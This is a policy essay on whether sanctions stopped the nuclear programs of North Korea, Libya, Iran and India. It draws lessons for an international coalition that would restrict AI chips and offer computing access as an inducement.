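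In February 2019, at a summit in Hanoi, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the Yongbyon complex if the United States would lift the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. President Trump refused because North Korea would have kept its existing weapons and its enrichment sites elsewhere. Kim's offer is good evidence that the sanctions hurt. It also suggests a limit on what they could achieve, since he offered to give up part of his capacity to make more bombs but none of the bombs he already had. In 2022 he declared the country's nuclear status irreversible.

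Millar and colleagues are more hopeful about bargaining. They note that North Korean officials have often offered to give up the weapons in exchange for security guarantees and normal relations, and they recommend easing sanctions in return for a verified freeze. They also acknowledge that North Korea has violated agreements containing such promises. North Korea might well have accepted a freeze in 2019, but the case that it would have disarmed fully is much weaker. It is weaker still because the heaviest sanctions came after the weapons program had succeeded, as they had in Pakistan.

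### Russia and the end of UN monitoring

Until 2017 the United States, China and Russia disagreed about how hard to press North Korea but still voted together. Their joint voting ended in May 2022, when China and Russia vetoed an American proposal to tighten sanctions after a series of missile tests. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and it soon needed artillery shells that North Korea could supply.

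On March 28, 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts, which had investigated sanctions violations since 2009 and had been looking into the arms trade between Russia and North Korea. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The sanctions have no expiry date and remain legally binding, and the UN committee was still amending its blacklist in November 2026 (Mr. Sanctions, *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List*, 2026). But the panel's mandate had to be renewed every year, so a single permanent member could end the monitoring without winning a vote to lift the sanctions.

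Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and several European countries, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to fill the gap. The team can publish detailed findings, but it has no UN authority, and China and Russia, the countries that matter most to North Korea's trade, are not members. Both still host North Korean workers. The team reports that about 10,000 new workers arrived in China in the year to January 2026, and that Russia had between 15,000 and 30,000 at the end of 2025. Some of those in Russia were making military drones, and the Russian government has used student visas to disguise them.

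Russia now buys from North Korea and supplies it, as well as protecting it. The two countries signed a strategic partnership treaty in June 2024, and North Korea then sent around 15,000 combat troops to support the Russian war effort. North Korea has received money, food and energy in return for troops and munitions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025*. How much Russia pays is unclear.

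The economy has since recovered. The Bank of Korea estimates that output grew by more than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 and is now above its 2017 level, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). The bank attributes the growth to cooperation with Russia, more trade with China and domestic projects. Some of the rebound would have come even without Russia's help, when the borders reopened after the pandemic.

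Great-power rivalry therefore made existing weaknesses worse. Chinese enforcement was already lax while the panel was still working, and North Korea had completed its nuclear tests and flown intercontinental missiles before Russia changed sides. Russia mainly helped by protecting North Korea legally and diplomatically and by buying its weapons in large quantities, when the trade bans might otherwise have kept the economy smaller.

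Western governments have kept adding sanctions. In October 2026 the European Union sanctioned more North Koreans and Russian organizations over Pyongyang's weapons programs (Reddy, 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*). That month, eleven countries and the EU called for continued enforcement, and North Korea's foreign ministry answered that pressure would not affect its position as a nuclear state (The Korea Times, 2026, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*).

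Estimates of North Korea's nuclear arsenal vary widely. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put it at about 60 warheads in January 2026, ten more than a year earlier, according to Metro Shinmun's *北 핵탄두 1년 새 10개 늘어 60개 추정* (2026). In August, Trump put it at 57. South Korea's defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, then told parliament that the usual estimate was between 80 and 120. He later said that range came from a private research institute, according to Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026).

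### Did sanctions slow the program?

Sanctions did not stop North Korea, but they may have made its weapons slower and more expensive to build. This is the more reasonable defense of the policy, but it is hard to check because nobody can observe the program North Korea would have had without sanctions.

Estimates of North Korea's warheads offer little support for the claim that sanctions slowed its program. SIPRI estimated that the country had 10 to 20 warheads in January 2018, just after the toughest sanctions began, and about 60 in January 2026. Both figures depend on guesses about how much uranium it enriches at sites that inspectors cannot visit, but a large slowdown should still have shown up in the estimates, and none does. Trade bans were a poor way to slow warhead production because North Korea mines its own uranium.

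Missiles depend more on foreign parts, so cutting off supplies had a better chance of working. Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that traces weapons, examined a North Korean missile that Russia had fired at the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January 2024. It found more than 290 foreign electronic components, most of them from companies based in the United States. Markings showed that the missile had been assembled no earlier than March 2023. Within about ten months, North Korea had built the missile with recent foreign parts and shipped it to Russia, and Russia had fired it. Export controls had not caused a long delay, at least for small commercial components.

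Examining the same missile does not reveal what North Korea paid for those parts. Better evidence would have to come from its purchasing network: invoices showing the brokers' markups, messages about late shipments, or designs that engineers changed because a part never arrived. Court cases against smugglers have revealed some of this evidence, but not enough to calculate the total cost. It is safe to assume that smuggling costs more than ordinary buying, but whether the extra cost delayed any weapons is unknown.

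The clearest slowdown came from the 1994 Agreed Framework. North Korea stopped work that year on two larger reactors and never finished them. By most estimates, the two could together have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Its one working reactor stayed shut for eight years. The threat of sanctions helped to produce the agreement, but North Korea complied in return for oil, promised reactors and the prospect of better relations. The agreement did not prevent the enrichment program, but it kept North Korea's stock of plutonium far smaller than it could have been.

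### Nuclear weapons without imports, AI without chips

North Korea could continue its nuclear program despite its isolation partly because the program was small and needed few continuing imports. Its engineers based the Yongbyon reactor on an old British design that was publicly available. They later got centrifuge technology from Pakistan's Abdul Qadeer Khan. Once they had the designs, they could mine uranium, produce plutonium and build more centrifuges at home, using smuggled parts and materials where necessary.

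North Korea cannot make the chips needed for frontier AI, and smuggling them in would be much harder than smuggling missile parts. There is no public evidence that it has obtained advanced AI chips in quantity. Resolution 2397 bans their sale to North Korea under its general ban on machinery and electronics, but components like those found in the Kharkiv missile have still got through. A missile needs a few hundred ordinary parts, which a broker can buy in small lots from many distributors. The thousands of scarce processors in a large training cluster would be much harder to collect that way.

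Money is no longer North Korea's main obstacle. Each billion dollars of cryptocurrency it steals would buy about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 2025 prices, if it could find a seller. These chips would fill around 4,000 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, and would need roughly 45 megawatts of steady power, including cooling. North Korea smuggles coal by the shipload, so it could move the servers. It would have more trouble buying them unnoticed, keeping them supplied with electricity and repairing them without the manufacturer's help.

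North Korea may not need chips at home. Its computer workers in China and Russia already use false identities to get foreign jobs, and could use the same methods to rent computing power from a foreign data center. North Korean hackers also exploit other people's AI. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Google found a suspected North Korean group abusing its victims' AI coding assistants to spread malicious software. This takes almost no hardware, so a chip embargo would not prevent it.

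North Korea has no known chip stockpile, but this is only weak evidence that denial works, since there is also no public sign that the government has tried to train a frontier model. It may prefer to use models that others have built. If it did try, the coalition would be in a better position than the governments that tried to stop its bomb, because the coalition could restrict something North Korea has to keep buying from abroad. The coalition would still need China and Russia to enforce the restriction and to stop North Koreans from using data centers in those countries.

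## Libya and Iran, where sanctions came with inducements

Libya and Iran had relations with the United States almost as bad as North Korea's. Yet while under sanctions, both accepted limits on their nuclear programs in return for inducements, Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2015. Both bargains later ended badly for the government that made the concessions, which makes similar bargains harder to offer now.

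### Libya's sanctions and secret talks

Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 and was looking for a nuclear weapon within a year. China refused to sell him one, and Pakistan and India later turned him down, so Libya began a secret enrichment program. His main quarrel with the United States was over terrorism. Washington stopped buying Libyan oil in 1982, banned most trade in January 1986 and bombed Libya that April, after an attack on a Berlin disco killed American soldiers. Libya found other buyers for its oil, mainly Italy. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

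In 1991 American and British investigators accused two Libyan officials of the bombing, and Gaddafi would not hand them over. The UN Security Council banned arms sales and flights to Libya in 1992, and the next year it froze some Libyan funds and banned sales of certain oil equipment. It never stopped other countries from buying Libyan oil. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?*, report that output fell 30 percent in 1993 and that growth averaged less than 1 percent a year from 1992 to 1998. They blame low oil prices and mismanagement as well as sanctions.

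Gaddafi made concessions on Lockerbie long before he agreed to give up nuclear weapons work. In July 1995, while UN sanctions were fully in force, Libya decided to revive its enrichment work. It bought 20 complete centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200 from Pakistan's Abdul Qadeer Khan. In April 1999 it surrendered the two Lockerbie suspects for trial in the Netherlands, and the Security Council suspended the sanctions.

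American and British officials met Libyan officials in secret the next month. Libya offered to give up its chemical weapons and, by some accounts, its other unconventional weapons programs as well. The Clinton administration put the offer aside. The families of the Lockerbie victims wanted their case settled first, and American intelligence saw no urgent danger in Libya's weapons programs.

Libya kept buying nuclear technology. It ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, obtained a bomb design from Khan and, in 2002, tested some centrifuges without uranium. But the secret talks had resumed in October 2001, and in 2002 President Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, agreed to offer Libya normal relations if it disarmed. In early March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan intelligence officers told the British they were ready to negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's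 *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*. Libya settled with the Lockerbie families that August for $2.7 billion. The Security Council formally ended its sanctions in September, but the United States kept its own.

On October 4, 2003, German and Italian authorities stopped the *BBC China*, a ship taking centrifuge parts to Libya. American and British experts were soon inspecting Libyan weapons sites. On December 19 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. By the end of January an American airlift had removed about 25 metric tons of equipment and documents.

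### Why Gaddafi gave up the program

Bush administration officials credited the war in Iraq for Libya's decision to disarm, which Libya announced six days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. Vice President Dick Cheney called the decision one of the war's great by-products. Former Clinton officials replied that Libya had offered to disarm in 1999, when no invasion was imminent.

Both arguments have weaknesses. Libya took delivery of centrifuges and uranium after its 1999 offer, so the offer is poor evidence that Gaddafi would have disarmed without further pressure. But the talks were well advanced before the invasion of Iraq, and by late 2003 the occupation was tying down the American army. Jentleson and Whytock accept that the war may have influenced Gaddafi's decision, but they doubt that force was the most important cause.

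Their own explanation compares three periods. Under President Reagan, the United States wanted Gaddafi gone and offered him nothing for changing his behavior, which failed. In the 1990s it narrowed its demands and won UN support for sanctions, but it would not negotiate, and Gaddafi moved only a little. After 1999 it combined, for the first time, threats he believed, demands that left him in power, and a reward for each concession. Libyan negotiators repeatedly asked for assurances that the United States would not use the talks to bring Gaddafi down, and they wanted one more assurance before they closed the deal in December 2003.

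Economic pain alone does not explain why Libya settled in 2003 rather than in the mid-1990s. By 2003 the UN sanctions had been out of force for more than four years, and annual oil revenue had roughly doubled, from under $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion in 2000–2003. Jentleson and Whytock argue that the remaining American sanctions still hurt the oil industry, which American companies had largely built. The head of Libya's National Oil Corporation said in 1999 that his engineers were searching junkyards for parts. Within the government, officials who wanted foreign investment had also prevailed over those who preferred defiance. Libya settled while its income was rising because it wanted more growth, which the United States could still prevent.

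Gaddafi also gave up rather little. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) writes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that Libya's program "failed, over and over again, for three decades". It had money and Khan's help but too few competent engineers and managers. The chance of success, *s* in the inequality for deterrence, was very low. How much this influenced Gaddafi's decision depends on whether he knew it. The program's last head told Braut-Hegghammer that it had been five years from a weapon. She considers this unrealistic, but he may have believed it at the time.

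The seizure of the *BBC China* also gave the Libyans less reason to continue their nuclear program, because it showed them that Western intelligence had found their supplier. A chip embargo would need to have the same effect on a smuggling network.

The prospect of American investment and the promise to leave Gaddafi alone probably made the deal attractive, while the invasion of Iraq and the seizure of the ship hastened it. We cannot tell from the evidence how much each factor mattered, because Gaddafi made the decision alone and his officials later had reasons to describe it flatteringly. But nothing in the evidence suggests that sanctions would have worked without an offer to end them.

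### What other governments learned from Gaddafi's fall

The United States delivered most of the economic relief within nine months. It ended its travel ban in February 2004, allowed most trade in April and removed most remaining sanctions in September. Libya stayed on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism until 2006, and that listing blocked arms sales.

Libyan officials whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in 2005 and 2006 still felt cheated, she recounts in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. They had expected an economic revival and Western weapons, and had asked for a security guarantee that they never received. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told her that his father had worried a great deal that Western governments might one day support an uprising against him if he had no nuclear program.

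That happened in 2011. Libyans rebelled in February, the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians in March, and NATO aircraft helped the rebels win. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. American and British officials could fairly say that they had never promised to protect him from his own people, but that would do little to reassure a government considering a similar deal.

Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry called the country's disarmament "an invasion tactic" and said that a country could keep the peace only through its own strength, according to The Japan Times (2016) and Snyder's *The “Libya Model” and What’s Next in North Korea* (2011). Ludovica Castelli writes for the Stimson Center that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West in return for what Khamenei compared to a child's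 candy.

These statements exaggerate Libya's influence on other states. North Korea had already tested two nuclear devices by 2011. Before talks in April 2013, Iranian hard-liners cited Libya to argue against any concessions, according to Common Dreams (2013), but Iran accepted an interim agreement seven months later. Libya's example may have had more influence on the kind of deal Iran would accept. Iran insisted on keeping an enrichment program that it could expand again, whereas Gaddafi had let the Americans fly his equipment away.

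### Iran's oil income and its centrifuges

An Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Iran said the plant was for civilian nuclear fuel. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006, aimed mostly at nuclear and missile goods, but Iran kept building centrifuges.

Between 2010 and 2012 the United States and the European Union tried to cut Iran's oil income. Congress passed laws that threatened foreign companies and banks with secondary sanctions, which are penalties on third parties that trade with the sanctioned state. The most important, signed at the end of 2011, could cut a foreign bank off from the American financial system if it handled payments for Iranian oil, unless its home country was steadily buying less. In July 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and barred European insurers from covering the tankers that carried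 it.

Iran exported about 2.5 million barrels of oil a day in 2011 and 1.5 million in 2012, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013). The EIA estimated that oil revenue fell from $95 billion to $69 billion, and later cautioned that even the lower figure assumed full payment in hard currency and no discounts. Oil had provided more than half of the Iranian government's revenue. The EU's insurance ban was especially effective because Asian importers also relied on European insurers, so it briefly halted shipments to countries that had not joined the embargo.

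Iran's oil sales to Europe fell 78 percent in 2012, but its sales to China fell only 21 percent and those to India 12 percent, according to the Rhodium Group, a research firm. Total exports dropped below a million barrels a day in July but recovered to nearly 1.5 million by December. High oil prices also offset some of the lost sales. Zawya (2013) reported that 2012 was still Iran's third-best year for oil earnings in recent history, assuming it sold every barrel at its official price. Income then fell again, to about $3.4 billion a month from crude oil in the first half of 2013, compared with $8 billion a month in 2011, according to an American estimate published in The Jerusalem Post.

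Over the same period Iran installed centrifuges faster than ever. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted them in its quarterly inspection reports.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil exports, barrels a day | 2.5 million | 1.5 million | about 1 million late in the year |
| Centrifuges installed by November | about 8,400 | about 13,200 | about 19,100 |

Only about half of the machines in the 2013 count were enriching uranium, and most were of an old, inefficient design. Export controls probably slowed Iran's move to better designs by making it hard to buy high-strength steel and carbon fiber abroad. But sanctions had clearly failed to deny Iran an enrichment program. Iran could make centrifuges itself, and each new row of them gave it more to trade away in negotiations.

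In the spring of 2013 the sanctions on Iran looked like a failed attempt at compellence, but within a year they appeared to have worked. In May 2013 Katzman (2013), in *Iran Sanctions*, a report for the US Congress, judged that they had hurt the economy without compelling Iran's leaders to compromise, and that their effect might be fading. The March 2014 edition, the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2014), judged that they had harmed the economy enough that those leaders accepted a deal.

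In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the country's isolation. The United States also softened its long-standing demand that Iran stop enriching uranium entirely. In secret talks in Oman, which began before the election, American officials indicated that Iran might keep a small enrichment program under inspection. Sanctions therefore helped to produce a deal, but on terms well short of the original American demand.

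Under the interim agreement of November 2013, Iran stopped expanding its nuclear program and stopped enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent. In return, it got only modest sanctions relief. A senior American official told Congress that the United States would hold Iranian crude exports more than 60 percent below their 2011 level during the talks, according to a Senate Energy Committee document. Iran therefore still stood to gain most of the relief from a final agreement.

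### The 2015 agreement

Iran reached that agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Its central limits were on enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Uranium in ore is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, fuel for a power station is usually 3 to 5 percent, and bomb material is around 90 percent.

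| | Before the deal | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | nearly 20% until the interim agreement | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile of low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |

Iran also agreed to disable the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium, to stop enriching uranium at its underground site at Fordow for 15 years, and to accept much wider inspections. It put the surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA seal. By American estimates, these measures lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. This would give other governments more time to respond if Iran broke the agreement.

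In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps, the Security Council ended its earlier sanctions, the EU dropped its oil embargo, and the United States suspended its secondary sanctions on oil and banking. Iran regained access to roughly $100 billion of its own money abroad, though the US Treasury thought only about half was free to spend. Oil exports returned to around their 2011 level, and the economy grew by more than 12 percent in the following year.

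Foreign investment came more slowly. The United States kept its own embargo on most trade with Iran, and large European banks stayed away for fear of American fines. Iran Air ordered about 180 aircraft from Airbus and Boeing but had received only three when the United States revoked the export licenses in 2018.

### From the American exit to war

President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored all the American sanctions by November. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the terms. The administration then listed twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment and withdrawal from Syria. Jentleson and Whytock's account of Libya suggests why this pressure was unlikely to succeed. The Iranian government could reasonably suspect that Washington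 wanted a different government in Tehran, whatever Iran did about uranium.

Iran stayed within the limits for another year while European governments tried, with almost no success, to keep trade going. It began to exceed the limits in 2019. By then its oil exports had fallen further than in 2012, probably to under 500,000 barrels a day at their lowest. In January 2021 it resumed enrichment to 20 percent, and that April it began enriching to 60 percent.

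Uranium enriched to 60 percent was much closer to bomb material than the percentage makes it seem. Of 1,000 uranium atoms from ore, seven are uranium-235. If the process loses none of the seven, enriching to 3.67 percent means removing about 810 of the other atoms. At 60 percent only about 12 atoms remain, and removing four more brings the uranium to about 90 percent.

The Biden administration tried to revive the agreement in 2021 and 2022. Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under a later president. American negotiators said they could not give one, because a president cannot bind a successor to an agreement that the Senate has not ratified, and the Senate would not have ratified this one. The talks also stalled over other matters, including IAEA questions about old nuclear sites, so it is unclear whether a guarantee would have saved them.

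On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and on June 22 the United States bombed three of them. Iran then stopped inspectors from visiting the damaged sites. In late August, Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause known as snapback, and the old UN sanctions returned on September 27.

The clause was drafted so that nobody could block it with a veto like the one Russia used to end UN monitoring in North Korea. If any party to the deal complained, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so neither Russia nor China could prevent the sanctions from returning.

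The nuclear deal kept Russia and China from vetoing the return of UN sanctions on Iran, but it had no way to make them enforce those sanctions. Both countries refused to do so and declared the move legally void. China was already buying most of Iran's oil in spite of American sanctions, so the UN measures probably added little to Iran's losses.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and killed Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's seaborne oil passes. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June. According to the AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), under the draft Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The United States and Iran set an August 17 deadline to agree on the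 rest and missed it.

Much of the dispute since then has been over who makes concessions first. Iran refused for months to discuss its nuclear program until it received sanctions relief and frozen funds. The United States wants nuclear concessions first and is blockading Iranian ports, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). Iran still has about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for as many as 11 weapons if enriched further, and inspectors believe most of it is in tunnels at Isfahan. In November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance and asked for access. Trump said the same month that the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). In early December, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran was willing to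 talk but did not trust the United States (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)).

### Why relief has to be believable

Sanctions persuade a government to stop something only if it expects them to end when it complies. Iran's oil exports fell drastically under sanctions in both 2013 and 2019, but it negotiated limits on its nuclear program the first time and began to abandon them the second. By 2019 Iran had complied with the agreement and still lost the sanctions relief it had been promised, so it had less reason to trust another offer. Other things had changed too, since Trump asked for much more than Obama had and Iran had practice in evading sanctions.

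A little arithmetic shows how quickly doubt reduces the value of an offer. Let *R* be what relief is worth in a year, *w* the chance in any year that the sanctions return although the target has complied, and *T* the length of the deal in years. If sanctions stay once they return, the relief a government can expect is

*R* × [(1 − *w*) + (1 − *w*)² + … + (1 − *w*)ᵀ]

Iran's relief from oil sanctions lasted less than three years, and the risk of such a reversal makes an offer of relief worth less. Suppose relief is worth 4 percent of national income a year for ten years. A government that fully trusted the other side would value it at 40 percent of one year's income. A 5 percent chance of reversal each year lowers that to about 30 percent, and a 20 percent chance lowers it to about 14 percent. At 20 percent, the sanctioning states would have to offer nearly three times as much relief to make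 up for the lost trust.

The formula leaves out what happens to the concession when sanctions relief ends. Iran had its centrifuges in storage and could restart them, while Libya could not get its equipment back. A cautious government will therefore prefer concessions it can reverse, which are worth less to the other side. Both sides could undo the 2015 Iran deal, which made it easier to reach but also easier to break.

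Miller's commentary for CNAS proposes three remedies. Presidents should consult Congress more closely, so that both parties have a stake in the bargain. Governments should use export credits and clearer legal advice to make sure business resumes. They should also be ready to lift sanctions imposed for other reasons if nuclear restraint requires it. The second and third remedies would have helped Iran's reformers in 2016. Consulting Congress is harder, because most Republicans opposed the 2015 deal from the start, even though Congress reviewed it, and winning their support would have required terms that Iran might have refused.

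Snapback clauses make it safer for a coalition to lift sanctions, but they also give banks and manufacturers reason to fear that the relief may be brief. A clause that required an independent finding of a violation would worry investors less. It would not have helped in 2018, though, because the United States restored its own sanctions without using the snapback clause.

### What an AI coalition could offer

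The obvious inducement for a state outside an AI regime is computing power, which the coalition would be withholding. If the state agreed to close its frontier project, the coalition could offer it the access to shared clusters that MIRI's plan gives to members, with enough capacity for hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses.

The location of the chips would matter a great deal. Suppose the coalition shipped 10,000 Nvidia H100s, worth about $310 million at 2025 prices, to the defector's territory. At the rate used earlier for a small cluster, they could take little more than a day to perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling that MIRI's draft sets for a training run. A run a hundred times larger would take almost four months. Governments would therefore have far less warning of a first violation than the roughly one year's warning of an Iranian bomb that they had under the 2015 deal.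 Inspectors would have to watch the work continuously, or the coalition would need a reliable way to switch the chips off from abroad.

Keeping the chips in coalition countries and letting the defector use them remotely would solve most of that problem, but it would also leave the defector dependent on suppliers that could cut it off within hours. Iran entered a similar arrangement in the 1970s, when it lent France about $1 billion and took a share in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant on French soil. Iran's revolutionary government at first lost interest in nuclear power, but when it later asked for its share of the uranium, France refused to supply it. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason to enrich at home. A government that remembers chip embargoes would probably make the same argument against relying on rented computing power.

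A compromise would be to put the clusters in a third country that both sides trust, under a contract that only an international body could suspend. The IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan is a small precedent. The agency has owned the reserve since 2019 and can sell the fuel to a country that loses its normal supply for political reasons. No country has needed it yet, so its ability to convince a suspicious government is untested. Computing power would also be harder to stockpile than fuel, because chips lose much of their value within a few years.

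The coalition could reduce the defector's risk by giving some benefits early and in a form the defector could keep. Hospital equipment, power stations and trained engineers stay in a country after a deal collapses. Iran kept the three airliners it had received. But a defector might take early benefits and then resume its project, so the coalition would want to match each delivery to a step that inspectors could confirm, roughly as in the Libyan talks.

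It also matters who receives the benefits. Jentleson and Whytock found that Libyan officials who wanted foreign investment reinforced the outside pressure on Gaddafi from within his government. Contracts that gave computing time directly to a defecting state's companies and universities could create a similar group, which would lose that computing time if the state restarted its project. This is less likely to work if the same companies expect to profit from the frontier project itself.

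Rewarding defectors also gives other states a reason to defect. If only governments with a forbidden project received cheap computing power, a few would start one in order to give it up in exchange. The coalition could avoid this by giving at least as much to states that had always complied. That would be expensive, but the access would have to be generous anyway to compete with what a state hoped to gain from its own frontier models.

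Some governments would want a promise of safety more than computing power. MIRI's draft keeps military strikes in reserve, so a defector might fear that closing its project would leave it weaker against the states that had threatened to bomb it. The coalition could promise not to attack a state that complied and not to use the agreement to bring down its government. Gaddafi obtained the second kind of assurance, and it lasted less than eight years. A coalition led by the United States would be asking the next government to trust a similar promise after what happened to Libya and Iran.

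## India and South Africa, which built what they were denied

Iranian officials cite the uranium that France would not deliver as a reason to enrich at home. India and South Africa came to the same view about many more products. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, other governments refused to sell one or both of them nuclear fuel, supercomputers, rocket technology, oil and weapons, and the two countries made substitutes for most of these. Some were as good as the imports, but others were poor or arrived twenty years late.

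### How an embargo creates a domestic industry

A new producer has to recover the cost of developing its product, and in a small market it has few sales over which to spread that cost. If development costs *F*, each unit then costs *c* to make, and domestic buyers want *Q* units, the producer breaks even at a price of

*c* + *F* / *Q*

If an engine costs $200 million to develop and $2 million apiece to build, a country that needs 100 of them breaks even at $4 million each. Nobody will develop the engine while a foreign company sells one for $3 million. Under an embargo, the foreign company can't sell to the country and smugglers charge perhaps $5 million, so a domestic engine becomes worth developing. But if the country needs only 20, the break-even price is $12 million, and smuggled engines are still cheaper.

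The government can change that result by paying for development itself or by promising to buy the engines at any price. An embargo makes this easier to defend politically. *Sanctioning South Africa* (1989), a paper in the *Cato Journal*, notes that people in a sanctioned country sometimes rally behind their rulers. The new producers also gain from keeping foreign rivals out. Connolly and Hanson (2016) feared this in Russia, where scarce money could go to protected, uncompetitive industries.

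The states imposing the embargo may gain only temporarily. Withholding an input lowers *s*, the target's chance of success, as long as the target has no substitute. Once it has one, *s* recovers and *h*, the harm a further embargo could do, falls.

### India's reactors and the 1998 sanctions

Canada was helping India build a second power reactor in Rajasthan when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Canada withdrew, and Indian engineers finished the reactor without it. The reactor entered service in 1981, 13 years after construction began. The first one, built with Canadian help throughout, had taken about eight years. India then built more reactors of the same type, most of about 220 megawatts, while Canada moved on to models more than three times as large.

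India found foreign fuel harder to replace than foreign engineering. It has little good uranium ore, and by 2008 a shortage had cut its reactors' output to around half of capacity. That year the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their ban on sales, and it began to import uranium. The ban had held back India's electricity supply for decades but had not stopped the country from making plutonium for weapons, which takes far less uranium.

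India tested several nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the United States imposed the sanctions its nonproliferation laws required. It cut aid, opposed World Bank loans and later restricted sales to about 200 Indian organizations. India raised $4.2 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad, and its economy grew by about 6 percent that year. The United States began waiving the sanctions within six months and lifted nearly all of them in September 2001, although India kept its weapons. The sanctions did not last long enough to create new industries in India, but India had already replaced much of what they restricted.

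### Supercomputers built from imported chips

In the 1980s India wanted supercomputers from the American company Cray for weather forecasting and research. American officials feared that Indian scientists would use them to design nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States let India have one modest machine for forecasting but delayed a more powerful one until it was obsolete, as Cray History's *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) recounts. According to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, the delays were the main reason India began a national supercomputer program in 1987.

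The Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988. C-DAC had three years and 300 million rupees to build a machine that could peak at a billion operations a second, according to its *Supercomputing in India*. It delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) put the cost at 370 million rupees, or about $12 million at that year's exchange rate, and the price of an advanced Cray at up to 300 million rupees. The first PARAM therefore cost about a quarter more than a Cray at that price, but its cost included development. C-DAC later sold copies for around $350,000.

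C-DAC kept the cost down by linking many cheap processors in the PARAM, which avoided the hardest part of Cray's design, building a few extremely fast ones. Programmers had to divide each calculation among the processors, which was easy for some problems and very hard for others, so the machine was less useful than its peak speed implied. C-DAC was able to buy the processors abroad, first from the British company Inmos and later from Intel, because American controls were much tighter on finished supercomputers than on ordinary microprocessors.

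Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the lost sale a "horror story" for American business and for nonproliferation. But Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own machine. Milhollin is right that the refusal delayed India and used up skilled labor. Indian engineers also learned to build such machines, though, and the refusal led a military laboratory to start its own parallel computer. After that, refusing to sell India a supercomputer of similar power achieved little.

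Cray returned to India about seven years after the refusal, with much better machines. C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs since 1991, four of them abroad, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, complained that the United States now wanted to stop India from developing a supercomputer industry. In 1998 C-DAC unveiled a PARAM capable of 100 billion operations a second (Down To Earth, *Giga hit or mega flop?*, 1998), less than a tenth the speed of the fastest American machine.

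### Twenty years for a rocket engine

A cryogenic rocket engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines, so it suits the upper stage of a rocket carrying a heavy communications satellite. In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy engines, and the technology to make more, from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for 2.35 billion rupees. Thakur, writing for an Indian military research center, reports that France had asked for 10 billion rupees.

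The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among exporters, and in May 1992 it sanctioned both agencies. Russia, which had inherited the contract, suspended it in October 1993. India eventually got seven engines without the technology, according to FlightGlobal. ISRO began its own engine project in 1994 and was soon spending almost half of its $330 million budget on the rocket that would use the engine.

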